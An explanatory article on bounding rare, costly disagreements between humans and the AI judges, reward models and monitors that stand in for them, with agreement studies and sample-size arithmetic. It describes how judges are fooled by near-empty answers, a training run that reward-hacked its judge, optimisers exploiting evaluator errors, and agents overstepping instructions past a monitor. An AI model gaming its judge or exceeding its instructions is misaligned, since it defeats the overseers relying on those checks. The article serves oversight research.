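# Tail-risk and worst-case guarantees for learned models of human overseers

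## What is a learned model of an overseer, and why is low average error not enough?

A learned model of an overseer is a machine-learning model that predicts how a human would judge an AI system's behaviour. Developers use such models in the human's place to score an AI system's answers during training and to approve or block its actions once it is in use. The overseer (H) is the human or panel of humans whose judgement sets the standard, and the overseer model (S) is the model that predicts that judgement. A disagreement is a case where S's verdict differs from the one H would have given. Most disagreements do little harm, as when a dull answer gets too high a score or a harmless command waits for permission it did not need. A few could do a great deal of harm, for instance if S approved a command that deletes a company's production database. A high-harm disagreement is one that would cause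 harm above a stated threshold if someone acted on S's verdict. Researchers working on tail-risk and worst-case guarantees try to bound how often high-harm disagreements occur, or how bad they can get, before any has happened.

### Why developers replace the human

Human judgement takes time, and AI systems now take more actions than people can check. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited permissions, and 720 needed to reach outside it. Under manual approval, each of the 720 would have stopped the work until a person responded. Instead, a separate reviewing agent approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials, and the other three ended with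 a question to the user. OpenAI also runs automatic review on every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) within the company. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, reports that OpenAI has monitored tens of millions of coding-agent trajectories.

Even humans who are nominally in charge have limited attention. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, but the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans but click through prompts.

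The wider research problem, called scalable oversight, is to find ways of assessing an AI system's actions that still work when the system is very capable. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2024) considers the case where people could understand any one action given enough time, but the system takes so many actions that they can spend little time on each. He thinks this case is more central than the one often discussed, in which an action is too subtle for any human to understand. The goal is then better judgement per hour of human labour. Shlegeris also distinguishes low throughput (too few judgements for a fixed amount of human labour) from high latency (judgements that arrive too late, leaving an agent idle). An overseer model helps with both because its verdicts take little human time and arrive almost immediately,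 but they are only predictions of what the overseer would have decided.

Overseer models take three forms. The oldest in common use is the reward model. People compare pairs of AI outputs and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a model to predict those preferences as a score, then use reinforcement learning to train the AI system to produce outputs that score well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, describes reward modelling as building a system that uses few resources to approximate a resource-intensive oversight signal.

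An AI judge does the same job with a general-purpose language model. The developer prompts the model with criteria and need not train it on ratings from a particular group of people. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists the advantages of AI judges as scale, speed and low cost, and their drawbacks as systematic errors, such as sensitivity to prompt wording or answer order. A systematic error recurs on the same kind of case, so repeating the judgement does not average it out. A judge that checks actions during deployment is usually called a monitor. One example is the classifier that Anthropic describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* as a substitute for a human approver.

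The remaining form is the imitator, which predicts what the overseer would do, whereas a judge predicts what the overseer would approve. Developers train imitators to reproduce demonstrations collected from people. For an imitator, a disagreement is an action that the overseer would not have taken. An imitator's errors take effect directly, with no separate system in between.

### Two gaps that look alike

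An overseer model can give a bad verdict because it fails to predict the human, or because it correctly predicts a human who is wrong. Length bias shows how hard these two causes are to tell apart. Reward models tend to favour longer answers, and Shah and colleagues offer two explanations. Raters may reward informative answers, which happen to be longer, and the model may have learned to favour length instead, so it fails to match the raters' judgment. Or raters may themselves prefer length, particularly when they are tired or cannot follow the content. In that case the model has learned their preference accurately, and modelling them more faithfully will not correct the bias.

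We can count both gaps in an experiment from Anthropic's post. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it. Testers blocked the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed, which leaves 110 that neither blocked.

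If the tester is the overseer, the classifier disagreed with the overseer in 806 of 1,053 cases, about 77%, which would make it a very poor overseer model. But it was far better than the people it replaced at judging whether a command was in fact dangerous. A bound on costly disagreement covers failures like the 6 commands that the human would have stopped and the model did not. It does not cover the 110 that both got wrong, because comparing their answers cannot reveal errors they share. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other settings.

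The value of a guarantee therefore depends on which human is the overseer. A perfect model of a distracted user approves whatever that user would approve. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and it conceded in an earlier post that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. Shah and colleagues set a much higher standard for amplified oversight, in which AI systems help a human to judge. Their standard is the verdict the human would reach if they fully understood the AI system's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. Choosing a better overseer brings the human's verdicts closer to the truth, but the gap between the model and the human remains. That gap may even widen, since careful verdicts take more effort and leave fewer examples to train on.

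### Average, tail and worst case

Let C(x) be the cost of acting on the verdict of S in case x when H would have decided otherwise, with C(x) = 0 wherever the two agree. Let D be the reference distribution, meaning the distribution of cases on which the developers tested S and measured its error rate. The following quantities then describe how badly S can fail:

- Average loss is L = E[C(x)], the mean cost over cases from D.
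- Tail probability is ε = P(C(x) > τ), the probability under D that the cost exceeds the threshold τ.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction α of cases. In symbols, CVaR_α = min over t of { t + E[max(C(x) − t, 0)] / α }.
- Worst-case loss is W = max C(x) over every x in a stated set, however improbable the case.

The familiar error rate, P(S(x) ≠ H(x)), is the average loss one gets by pretending that every disagreement costs 1.

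Models A and B are two hypothetical overseer models. Model A disagrees with the overseer on 2% of cases, with a loss of 1 each, and on a further 1 case in 100,000, with a loss of 100,000 each. Model B disagrees on 5% of cases, with a loss of 1 each, and never makes a high-loss error.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.001% | 5% |
| Average loss | about 1.02 | 0.05 |
| Tail probability (cost above 1,000) | 1 in 100,000 | 0 |
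| CVaR over the worst 1% | about 101 | 1 |
| Worst-case loss | 100,000 | 1 |

Model A is more accurate than Model B but worse on every other measure. Its ordinary errors contribute 0.02 to its average loss, and its rare high-loss errors contribute 100,000 × 0.00001 = 1. The worst 1% of Model A's cases consists of the 0.001% with a loss of 100,000 and another 0.999% with a loss of 1. Together they contribute about 1.01 to the average loss, and dividing by 0.01 gives a CVaR of about 101. The worst 1% of Model B's cases all have a loss of 1, so its CVaR is 1.

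A bound on one of these measures sometimes gives a bound on another. For every α, L ≤ CVaR_α ≤ W, provided that the set behind W includes every case D can produce. A worst-case guarantee is therefore the strongest, and it holds for any distribution over the same set. A bound on L also limits the tail, because losses are never negative. CVaR_α is at most L/α, and by Markov's inequality ε is at most L/τ. Model A's average loss is 1.02, so its CVaR over the worst 1% is at most 102, which is very close to the true figure. A bound on the tail probability alone does not limit the size of losses beyond the threshold, so it limits the average only if losses have a ceiling. No bound under D limits W, because the failure may lie on a case that D almost never produces.

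CVaR_α also measures how high the average loss could go if the distribution of cases changed. It is the highest average loss under any distribution that makes no case more than 1/α times as likely as D does. Model A's figure of 101 is what its average loss would be if its worst cases occurred a hundred times as often.

So the true average loss would have shown that Model A was worse. Developers seldom know that figure and usually have an error rate instead. An error rate of 2% guarantees only that severe errors make up no more than 2% of cases. If a single error can cause a loss of up to 100,000, the average loss could still be as high as about 2,000. Developers could try to estimate the average loss from a test, but a test of 1,000 random cases has only about a 1% chance of including one of Model A's severe errors. In the other 99 tests out of 100, the estimate is near 0.02 for Model A and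 0.05 for Model B, so the developer picks the wrong model.

Published measurements tend to share this weakness. Studies of AI judges mostly report agreement or correlation with human preferences. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that these measures show whether a judge ranks answers as people do, but not what it misses. The choice of test cases matters just as much. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, yet it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few rare, dangerous scenarios, so they built synthetic ones for their safety tests. They do not expect systems of this kind to provide deterministic guarantees.

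The example depends on Model A making the error that loses 100,000 just often enough to dominate its average. If Model A made that error once in 100 million cases instead, its average loss would fall to 0.021, below Model B's, and its CVaR over the worst 1% would be about 1.1, against 1 for Model B. Only the tail probability and the worst case would still clearly favour Model B. Whether those two measures should decide the choice depends on whether anyone could accept a loss of 100,000 even once, and on how many verdicts the model will give. At the original rate, ten million verdicts would include about 100 of these errors. Overseer models are needed because the volume of work is so large, and at that volume rare failures happen regularly.

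### When the average is enough

In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) identified low-stakes situations as the settings where average performance is enough. In these situations, people care very little about any small number of decisions, so only behaviour over long periods matters. In his formal definition, ρ is the largest difference in value that a single decision can make, and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can retrain the system on what has happened. Stakes are low when ρk, roughly the damage the system can do before developers correct it, is small compared with the total value at stake.

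In such a setting, developers can train on the decisions that actually come up, without having to anticipate the difficult ones. When the distribution of cases shifts, the system performs badly until developers retrain it on new data, but the harm stays small. Christiano supports this with a regret bound from online learning theory, which is proven for convex losses but is only a heuristic argument for neural networks.

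High-stakes settings are those in which one decision can do irreversible damage before any retraining. The stakes depend on the setting, not the model. If Model A and Model B both rule on actions where an error can do 100,000 units of damage, and retraining takes effect after 10,000 decisions, then ρk is a billion units for both. Model B happens never to make an error that large, but this can't be inferred from its 5% error rate. Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. Christiano describes a world in which every large change has to happen in thousands of small steps, and conditions still deteriorate because humans understand none of the steps.

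Christiano divided the alignment problem roughly into low stakes and handling catastrophes, and wrote that he could define the first but did not quite know how to formulate the second. He had attempted a formulation five years earlier in *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016), which defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. An agent acts over a series of episodes, each of which yields a transcript and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the developers can ask an oracle, such as a human quality analyst, whether any given transcript is catastrophic, and they can ask about invented transcripts before the agent has acted. The oracle should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in a situation it could reasonably be expected to handle. Once the agent is acting, there is no time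 to ask the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as immediate failure.

Two numbers describe performance in this model: the probability of catastrophic failure, and the total reward if no such failure occurs. They are kept separate so that a good average cannot offset a catastrophe. Being able to ask about invented cases matters just as much, because a learner that sees only samples from a distribution cannot reliably avoid catastrophes without strong statistical assumptions. A learner that can query the oracle about anything could, in principle, search every possible environment for a catastrophic transcript, train on whatever it finds, and repeat until it finds none. Christiano argues that this process provably converges for a competent learner, but it is infeasible because the search grows exponentially. He proposed adversarial training, in which a second system searches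 for failures, as a tractable approximation, though he did not think it could work alone.

The argument assumes that some policy is never catastrophic, whatever the environment does. One reply to the post called this a strong assumption. If the oracle judged by outcomes alone and the environment could do anything computable, some environments would produce a catastrophe regardless of the agent's choices. Either the environment must be limited, or the oracle must judge the agent's decisions as well as the outcomes. Christiano noted that an action by a powerful AI system might be catastrophic but look inoffensive to a human, and concluded that the oracle should in general be a team of humans and AI systems more competent than the system in training. His model otherwise assumes that the oracle's verdicts are correct, so other methods must close the gap between human judgment and the truth.

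### Rare failures and cheap judges

Shah and colleagues raise the same difficulty in Google DeepMind's 2025 paper, starting from the practical problem of cost. Even if humans with AI assistance could determine whether any given action is acceptable, doing so for every action would be too expensive. They argue that overseeing a limited number of actions this way will probably keep an AI system from causing harm in the average case, but may not prevent significant harm from rare failures, especially when the cases in deployment differ from those in training. They see delegating oversight to a cheaper AI system as an increasingly common remedy. They call all such systems judge models, whether they serve as reward models and judges in training or as monitors in deployment.

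A judge model can examine far more inputs than a human can, which is how it is supposed to catch rare failures. But Shah and colleagues expect it to be less accurate than more resource-intensive oversight and typically weaker than the system it oversees. It also faces the hardest cases, because training has already made the AI system behave well in common situations. The judge therefore matters mainly in rare or new situations, where it has the least experience. Shah and colleagues think it unlikely that judges will generalise perfectly to arbitrary questions, and they want judges that register their own uncertainty and pass doubtful cases to a stronger model or a human (escalation). This still leaves the problem of rare failures open, because the judge has rare failures of its own that someone has to bound.

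The judge's systematic errors are much more dangerous than its intermittent ones. Shah and colleagues point out that a judge which misses a particular bad behaviour half the time still flags it the other half, and that this is likely enough to train the behaviour away or to catch the system in the act. Adding more judges offers limited protection against systematic errors because, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) argues, several judges may repeat the same mistake. Training against the judge increases the danger. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) calls an occasionally wrong evaluator a serviceable component, but a liability once it has final authority over an optimiser that runs for thousands of iterations, since the optimiser will find and exploit the cases where the evaluator is wrong. The cases that reach the overseer model then come from an induced distribution, shaped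 by the system that was trained or selected against it, so Model A's test results don't guarantee that its serious error will stay at 1 in 100,000.

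## How often, and on what, do today's judge models disagree with people?

In studies from 2025 and 2026, judge models agreed with people in about half to 96% of cases. Much of that range depends on how clear-cut the question is. Agreement was highest, at 96%, on *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, because its criteria are factual checks, such as whether a computed value falls within a tolerance. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators and an AI judge decided whether 90 AI responses broke rules against undesirable behaviour. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional work, experts spent over an hour on each comparison of finished work from their own occupations, and the researchers trained a grading model to imitate them. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people and two recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, compared 150 pairs of research ideas.

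| Source | What people judged | Judge–human agreement | Human–human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Factual criteria, pass or fail | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Rule violations, yes or no | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| *GDPval* | Better piece of work | 66% | 71% |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Better research idea | 64–65% | 44% |

The judge scores two to five points below people in the first three rows. In the last row it appears to score higher, but the human figure is very uncertain (interval 30% to 58%). In that row, GPT-5.6 Sol and the annotators preferred opposite ideas in only 10% of comparisons, the same share as between two annotators. In most mismatches, one side probably had a preference and the other called a tie.

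Judges are usually compared with how often humans agree with each other, which can be a low standard. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the medical benchmark HealthBench, two physicians marked whether answers met each criterion. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, and reviewers then settled the disputes. On a balanced accuracy score (balanced F1), the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the settled verdicts, but only 0.756 against each other. Part of this gap arises because the settled verdicts start from the physicians' own. Even so, a judge scored against the settled verdicts could reach the human–human figure while making many more mistakes than either physician.

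A judge's measured agreement with people can depend heavily on which human judgments it is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which judges agreed with experts in 66% to 96% of cases (median 83%). It also describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) argues that the modest score of HealthBench's automated grader is mostly due to disagreement among the physicians themselves, who disagreed on about 22.5% of cases. How graders perform on those disputed cases is still an open question.

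Disagreement among people can't explain every gap between them and the models. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tested nine reward models for video by introducing one known defect at a time and asking which version was better. On two defects that involve reusing frames, the median model chose correctly in 39.8% and 47.7% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. People scored 93% and 100% on a sample of 45 pairs for each defect.

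Reward models for text also vary widely in how often they agree with people. *DualEval* (2026) reports tests of two of them on 891 pairs of answers for which a person had picked a winner. A proprietary model predicted the winner in about 75% of pairs overall and a public model in about 62%, while guessing would give 50%. The test left out ties, which makes the task easier.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) designed *RewardBench 2*, the best-known recent benchmark for reward models, to measure correctness rather than agreement with people, because human preferences are subjective. They evaluated over 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them with one correct answer and three wrong ones. The best model listed averaged 84.1% across six domains, scoring 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on whether an answer follows a precise instruction. People checked many of the labels by hand, but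 the labels for factual accuracy came from two language models that had to agree, and people only spot-checked them. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) also starts from the scores of AI judges, which people then verify. Its annotators agreed with one another 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion.

### What an agreement rate leaves unknown

A raw agreement rate can be high simply because most cases pass. For *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of instruction-following, three AI judges agreed with one another on 94% to 96% of items. But about 90% of the items that reached a judge passed, so two judges would have agreed on about 85% by chance. If a person passed 90% of items, a judge that approved everything would agree with that person on 90% of them and miss every failure.

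Cohen's kappa corrects the observed agreement p for the agreement e expected by chance, using the formula κ = (p − e) / (1 − e). A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The agreement in *ComplexIF* gives a kappa between 0.53 and 0.64. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used kappa to evaluate AI judges on 1,994 items, each with three human annotations. Pairs of humans had an average kappa of 0.801, and 27 of the 54 judges passed the paper's test for human-level agreement.

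Several judges err on the side of approval, which kappa does not show. When a judge decides whether to allow an action, a wrong approval usually matters more than a wrong refusal. The AI judge in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) scored answers an average of 6.4 percentage points higher than human graders did. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) compared two judges with energy experts and found large gaps on about 5% of ratings for Claude Sonnet 4 and 11% for GPT-4.1-mini. In the worst cases, both judges tended to overrate answers that were fluent but partly wrong, including some with invented figures.

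An average can also hide a group of cases where agreement is much lower. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared how a group of 90 physicians and a group of 45 graded AI answers to medical questions in Chinese. The physicians' agreement score fell below 0.6 in 5.3% to 6.5% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but in about 28% of cases for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. These low-agreement cases account for the two models' lower averages.

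None of these studies weights a disagreement by the harm it would cause, and no published study seems to have done so. The closest attempts are *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) and *UtilityBench* (2026). The first uses a version of kappa that penalises a verdict more the further it lies from the human's on an ordered scale, but this distance doesn't measure harm. The second weights errors by their consequences, but these are an AI model's errors in answering questions, not a judge's disagreements with people.

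Attaching costs to disagreements would itself require judgement. The costs in *UtilityBench* come from AI judges, whose ranking of 1,500 records by severity correlated at 0.71 with a ranking by 25 people. That is a fair match across the whole range, but it doesn't show that they agree on the few most severe records. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) gives more reason for doubt. It reports that the severity of language models' errors is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few errors are far worse than the rest. Its two AI judges rated severity on a nine-level scale for 60,568 records, and their weighted kappa was only 0.285. The fine scale and a tendency to disagree about long, hedged answers partly explain the low agreement.

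The judge in *EUDAIMONIA* disagreed with annotators in 24 of 180 comparisons, but that rate would be the same whether these were borderline cases or serious violations that the judge had approved. Noise in the human labels also limits how rare anyone can show serious disagreements to be.

A panel of judges is weaker when its members make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges by the standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). A panel may also fail to predict the people it is meant to stand in for. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people chose which of two AI answers containing ads they preferred, with ties allowed. The best general-purpose judges matched the human label about half the time, and a majority vote among eight of them did worse than one small model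 trained on human preferences.

### Verdicts that flip

Some disagreements come from changes that should not affect the verdict, such as showing the judge the same two answers in the opposite order. *Distill, Debate, Discover* tested this and found that Claude Opus 4.8 kept its verdict on an idea's significance or clarity in only 72% to 76% of comparisons. On novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness, it kept at least 80% of its verdicts, and GPT-5.6 Sol kept at least 89%.

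*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the original RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, including paraphrases, typing errors and changes of layout. All ten leading reward models tested lost accuracy, sometimes falling below chance. One reason is that high scores on the original maths questions partly measured recognition of the format, because correct answers always used one format and wrong answers another. Swapping the formats could cut accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

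Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. The table compares its accuracy with that of a model trained in the standard way, before and after the alterations.

| Type of prompt | Standard training: original, altered | Paraphrase training: original, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, 78.3% | 90.5%, 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6%, 54.1% | 66.4%, 57.7% |
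| Safety | 84.6%, 75.3% | 78.9%, 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6%, 65.9% | 84.9%, 69.1% |

The repair reduces the drop in every row, and it also works on alterations that the training did not include. However, it somewhat lowers accuracy on the original prompts. On safety, the repaired model is less accurate even on the altered prompts, so its verdicts are more consistent but more often wrong. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because their training data contained no explicit safety examples.

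A judge can also accept an answer with no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied judges that compare an answer with a reference solution and reply yes or no. They noticed the problem when a training run collapsed because the model had learned to produce short, empty answers that its judge marked as correct. They then tried ten such answers on a range of judges. On questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66.2% of the time on average, Qwen2.5 72B 51.4% and GPT-4o 10.4%. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 averaged below 1%, though Claude 4 accepted one of the ten answers 4.1% of the time.

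To fix this, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 answers to a set of 160,000 training examples, each cut off after its first sentence and labelled as wrong. The judges trained on this data accepted at most 0.2% of the empty answers on the same questions. On a second set of questions, the larger judge still accepted one of the empty answers 5.1% of the time.

Their results also show that an agreement score is a poor measure of this kind of failure. The smaller repaired judge and an earlier specialised judge agreed equally well with GPT-4o on ordinary answers, each with a kappa of 0.91. On the second set of questions, however, the earlier judge accepted one empty answer 11.5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the repaired judge. Ordinary test cases rarely contain such answers, so the two judges would score equally well on a benchmark.

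Tests of this kind on AI agents are still small. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, a testing tool from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) altered 16 records of agents' work so that each contained a violation. Three judges caught 14 of them and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 89%. On student essays scored from 1 to 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score to only 4 of 10 paraphrased versions. Dev and colleagues found no judge that was reliable on all four benchmarks.

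### What the model is copying

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to work out which biases models copy from people and which they add. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature. Across the five features, the models' preference conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Further training on rewritten answers marked as worse reduced this to 32.5%.

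Reward models mostly copy people's preference for lists accurately. Both strongly preferred answers with lists, and they disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. In a sample of 2,500 training examples, people had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one.

The reward models' preference for jargon looks more like a distortion. In the training data, people had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time, a slight preference that may well reflect other merits of those answers. On the rewritten pairs, reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. This may be partly because a model that always picks the answer more likely to win will choose jargon every time if it has nothing else to go on, even though people chose it only slightly more than half the time.

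Better training could remove that distortion, but not a mistake that the evaluators really make. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, AAAI conference, 2026) studied how well people check an AI system that they know is usually right. In the study, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation involving Lojban, a constructed language. Participants gave a probability for each answer, saw GPT-4's answer, revised their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. About half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

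The extra guidance didn't help. Participants who had it answered 73% of questions correctly and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone who accepted GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75%. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their written explanations suggest this was because they often took finding nothing that contradicted GPT-4 as support for its answer. The guidance was also of limited use, since experts thought only 39% of the research questions for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

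An earlier experiment by the same team, with 192 participants and GPT-3.5, had a similar result. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who could question it freely were right 69% of the time. Showing them the model's arguments for both answers raised their accuracy to 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rising confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Their main experiment had no group that did research before seeing GPT-4's answer, so we cannot tell how much of the effect came from the bias and how much from hard questions and unhelpful sources. Participants' own research helped somewhat, since they moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to simple methods of oversight, and say that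 the bias may be weaker with expert judges or stronger methods.

Like the perfect model of a distracted user, a perfect model of these participants would keep their mistakes. Let T(x) be the correct verdict on case x, H(x) the overseer's and S(x) the model's. Then

|P(H ≠ T) − P(S ≠ H)| ≤ P(S ≠ T) ≤ P(H ≠ T) + P(S ≠ H).

If the overseer is wrong in 26% of cases and the model disagrees with the overseer in 2%, the model is wrong in 24% to 28% of cases. If the model never disagrees with the overseer, it is wrong in the same 26%.

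Collecting more labels does not remove the bias and can make it worse. If 70% of evaluators would accept a particular wrong answer, a single evaluator chosen at random rejects it 30% of the time, but a majority of 101 evaluators accepts it almost every time, and so does a model that predicts the majority correctly.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

A developer could try to work out what the evaluator believed when giving a verdict, instead of copying the verdict. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes doing this with an explicit model of the evaluator's beliefs. In simplified notation, let V(x) be how much the evaluator values behaviour x, and let b(x) be the behaviour they believe took place when x happens. Their feedback reflects V(b(x)), but an ordinary reward model treats it as V(x). A developer who knew b could use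 the feedback to learn V and then apply V to what the AI system really did.

Suppose an evaluator approves a software change because they wrongly believe the agent tested it. An ordinary reward model learns from this that untested changes are acceptable. If we also model the evaluator's beliefs, the approval is instead evidence that they value tested changes.

Even complete knowledge of b may not settle what the evaluator values. If the evaluator never suspects that an agent has skipped the tests, their feedback can't show how much they would mind. Lang and Forré analyse when this ambiguity remains. They also introduce a weaker requirement, belief model covering, so that the method depends less on an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs. In practice, they suggest adapting foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) and using the models' internal representations to mimic those beliefs.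 They describe this part of the proposal as preliminary.

A model that corrects for the evaluator's false beliefs should disagree with the evaluator wherever those beliefs led to a wrong verdict, but an agreement test would count these corrections as errors. To tell corrections from mistakes, developers need cases where they know the right verdict independently of the evaluator, as Recchia and colleagues did for their 48 questions. Such cases are hardest to find where the AI system knows more than the people who check it.

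## How many human labels show that a costly disagreement is rare?

Suppose a developer draws n cases at random from the reference distribution, asks the overseer for a verdict on each, and finds no costly disagreement (one whose cost exceeds the threshold τ). If the true tail probability is ε, a test comes out this clean with probability (1 − ε)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of ε at which that would happen only 5% of the time:

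(1 − ε)^n = 0.05, so ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. A thousand cases with no costly disagreement give an upper bound on the rate of about 3 in 1,000. The 95% is how often the method gives a bound that holds, not the probability that this particular model's rate is below the bound.

Model A, the hypothetical overseer model that makes an error costing 100,000 once in 100,000 cases, has a 90.5% chance of passing a 10,000-case test without a costly disagreement. Showing that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 labels with no failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the figure as 299,572 and compares sample sizes like this with those of eight safety test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. That suite is large enough to show a failure rate of at most 1%, which takes 299 cases with no failure,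 but passing all 2,100 prompts would only show a rate of at most about 1 in 700.

If the test does turn up failures, the developer needs the Clopper–Pearson bound. For k failures in n cases, it is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance of occurring, which is a quantile of the beta distribution:

ε_max = Beta⁻¹(0.95; k + 1, n − k).

With k = 0, this gives the formula above. The table lists roughly how many labels a developer needs for each number of failures at 95% confidence.

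| Rate to be shown | No failures | 1 failure | 2 failures | 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,290 | 7,750 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 630,000 | 775,000 |

A lower confidence level requires fewer tests, but the number needed still rises with the number of failures. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying trained control policies, reports that showing a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 test runs if none fail and 132 if three fail.

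To have a good chance of passing, a model also needs a failure rate well below the limit. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 has a 5% chance of no failures in 300,000 cases, while a model with a rate of 1 in a million has a 74% chance.

Recchia and colleagues' participants spent 20 minutes researching a question. At that rate, 300,000 labels would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person. Kaur also calculates how many cases are needed based on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts undecided between a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and half that rate, and who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, needs about 921,000 clean cases.

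### The limit in life-critical software

Engineers faced the same arithmetic problem when software began to control aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test a system whose probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. The expected time to the first failure is more than a million years with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

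Extrapolating from the rate at which testers find and fix bugs did not make the approach workable. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the model predicted an acceptable failure rate, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

They allowed one exception, for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can run through them quickly in a test. This exception is hard to apply to an overseer model. The model can judge a case in seconds, but the tester must also ask the human whether each judgment is right, and the human's time is too scarce for that.

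Littlewood and Strigini preferred to calculate the probability of future success directly. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. It therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another t₀ hours. If we count cases instead of hours, after 300,000 labels with no costly disagreement, there is only about a 3% chance that the next ten million verdicts will also have none.

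A stronger conclusion needs strong prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini considered the developer's track record, formal proofs and redundant versions of the software as sources of that belief, and found that even a combination of them would not be enough. Very reliable products do exist. Telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but the evidence came from running very many copies in service. For an overseer model, that kind of evidence would come only after costly errors had already caused harm.

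### When later cases differ from the test

The binomial bounds assume that cases are independent and all have the same probability of failure. In practice, a somewhat looser condition called exchangeability is enough. It requires that every ordering of the test cases and later cases, taken together, be equally probable. A long exchangeable sequence behaves as if every case had the same unknown failure rate, and the bound applies to that rate.

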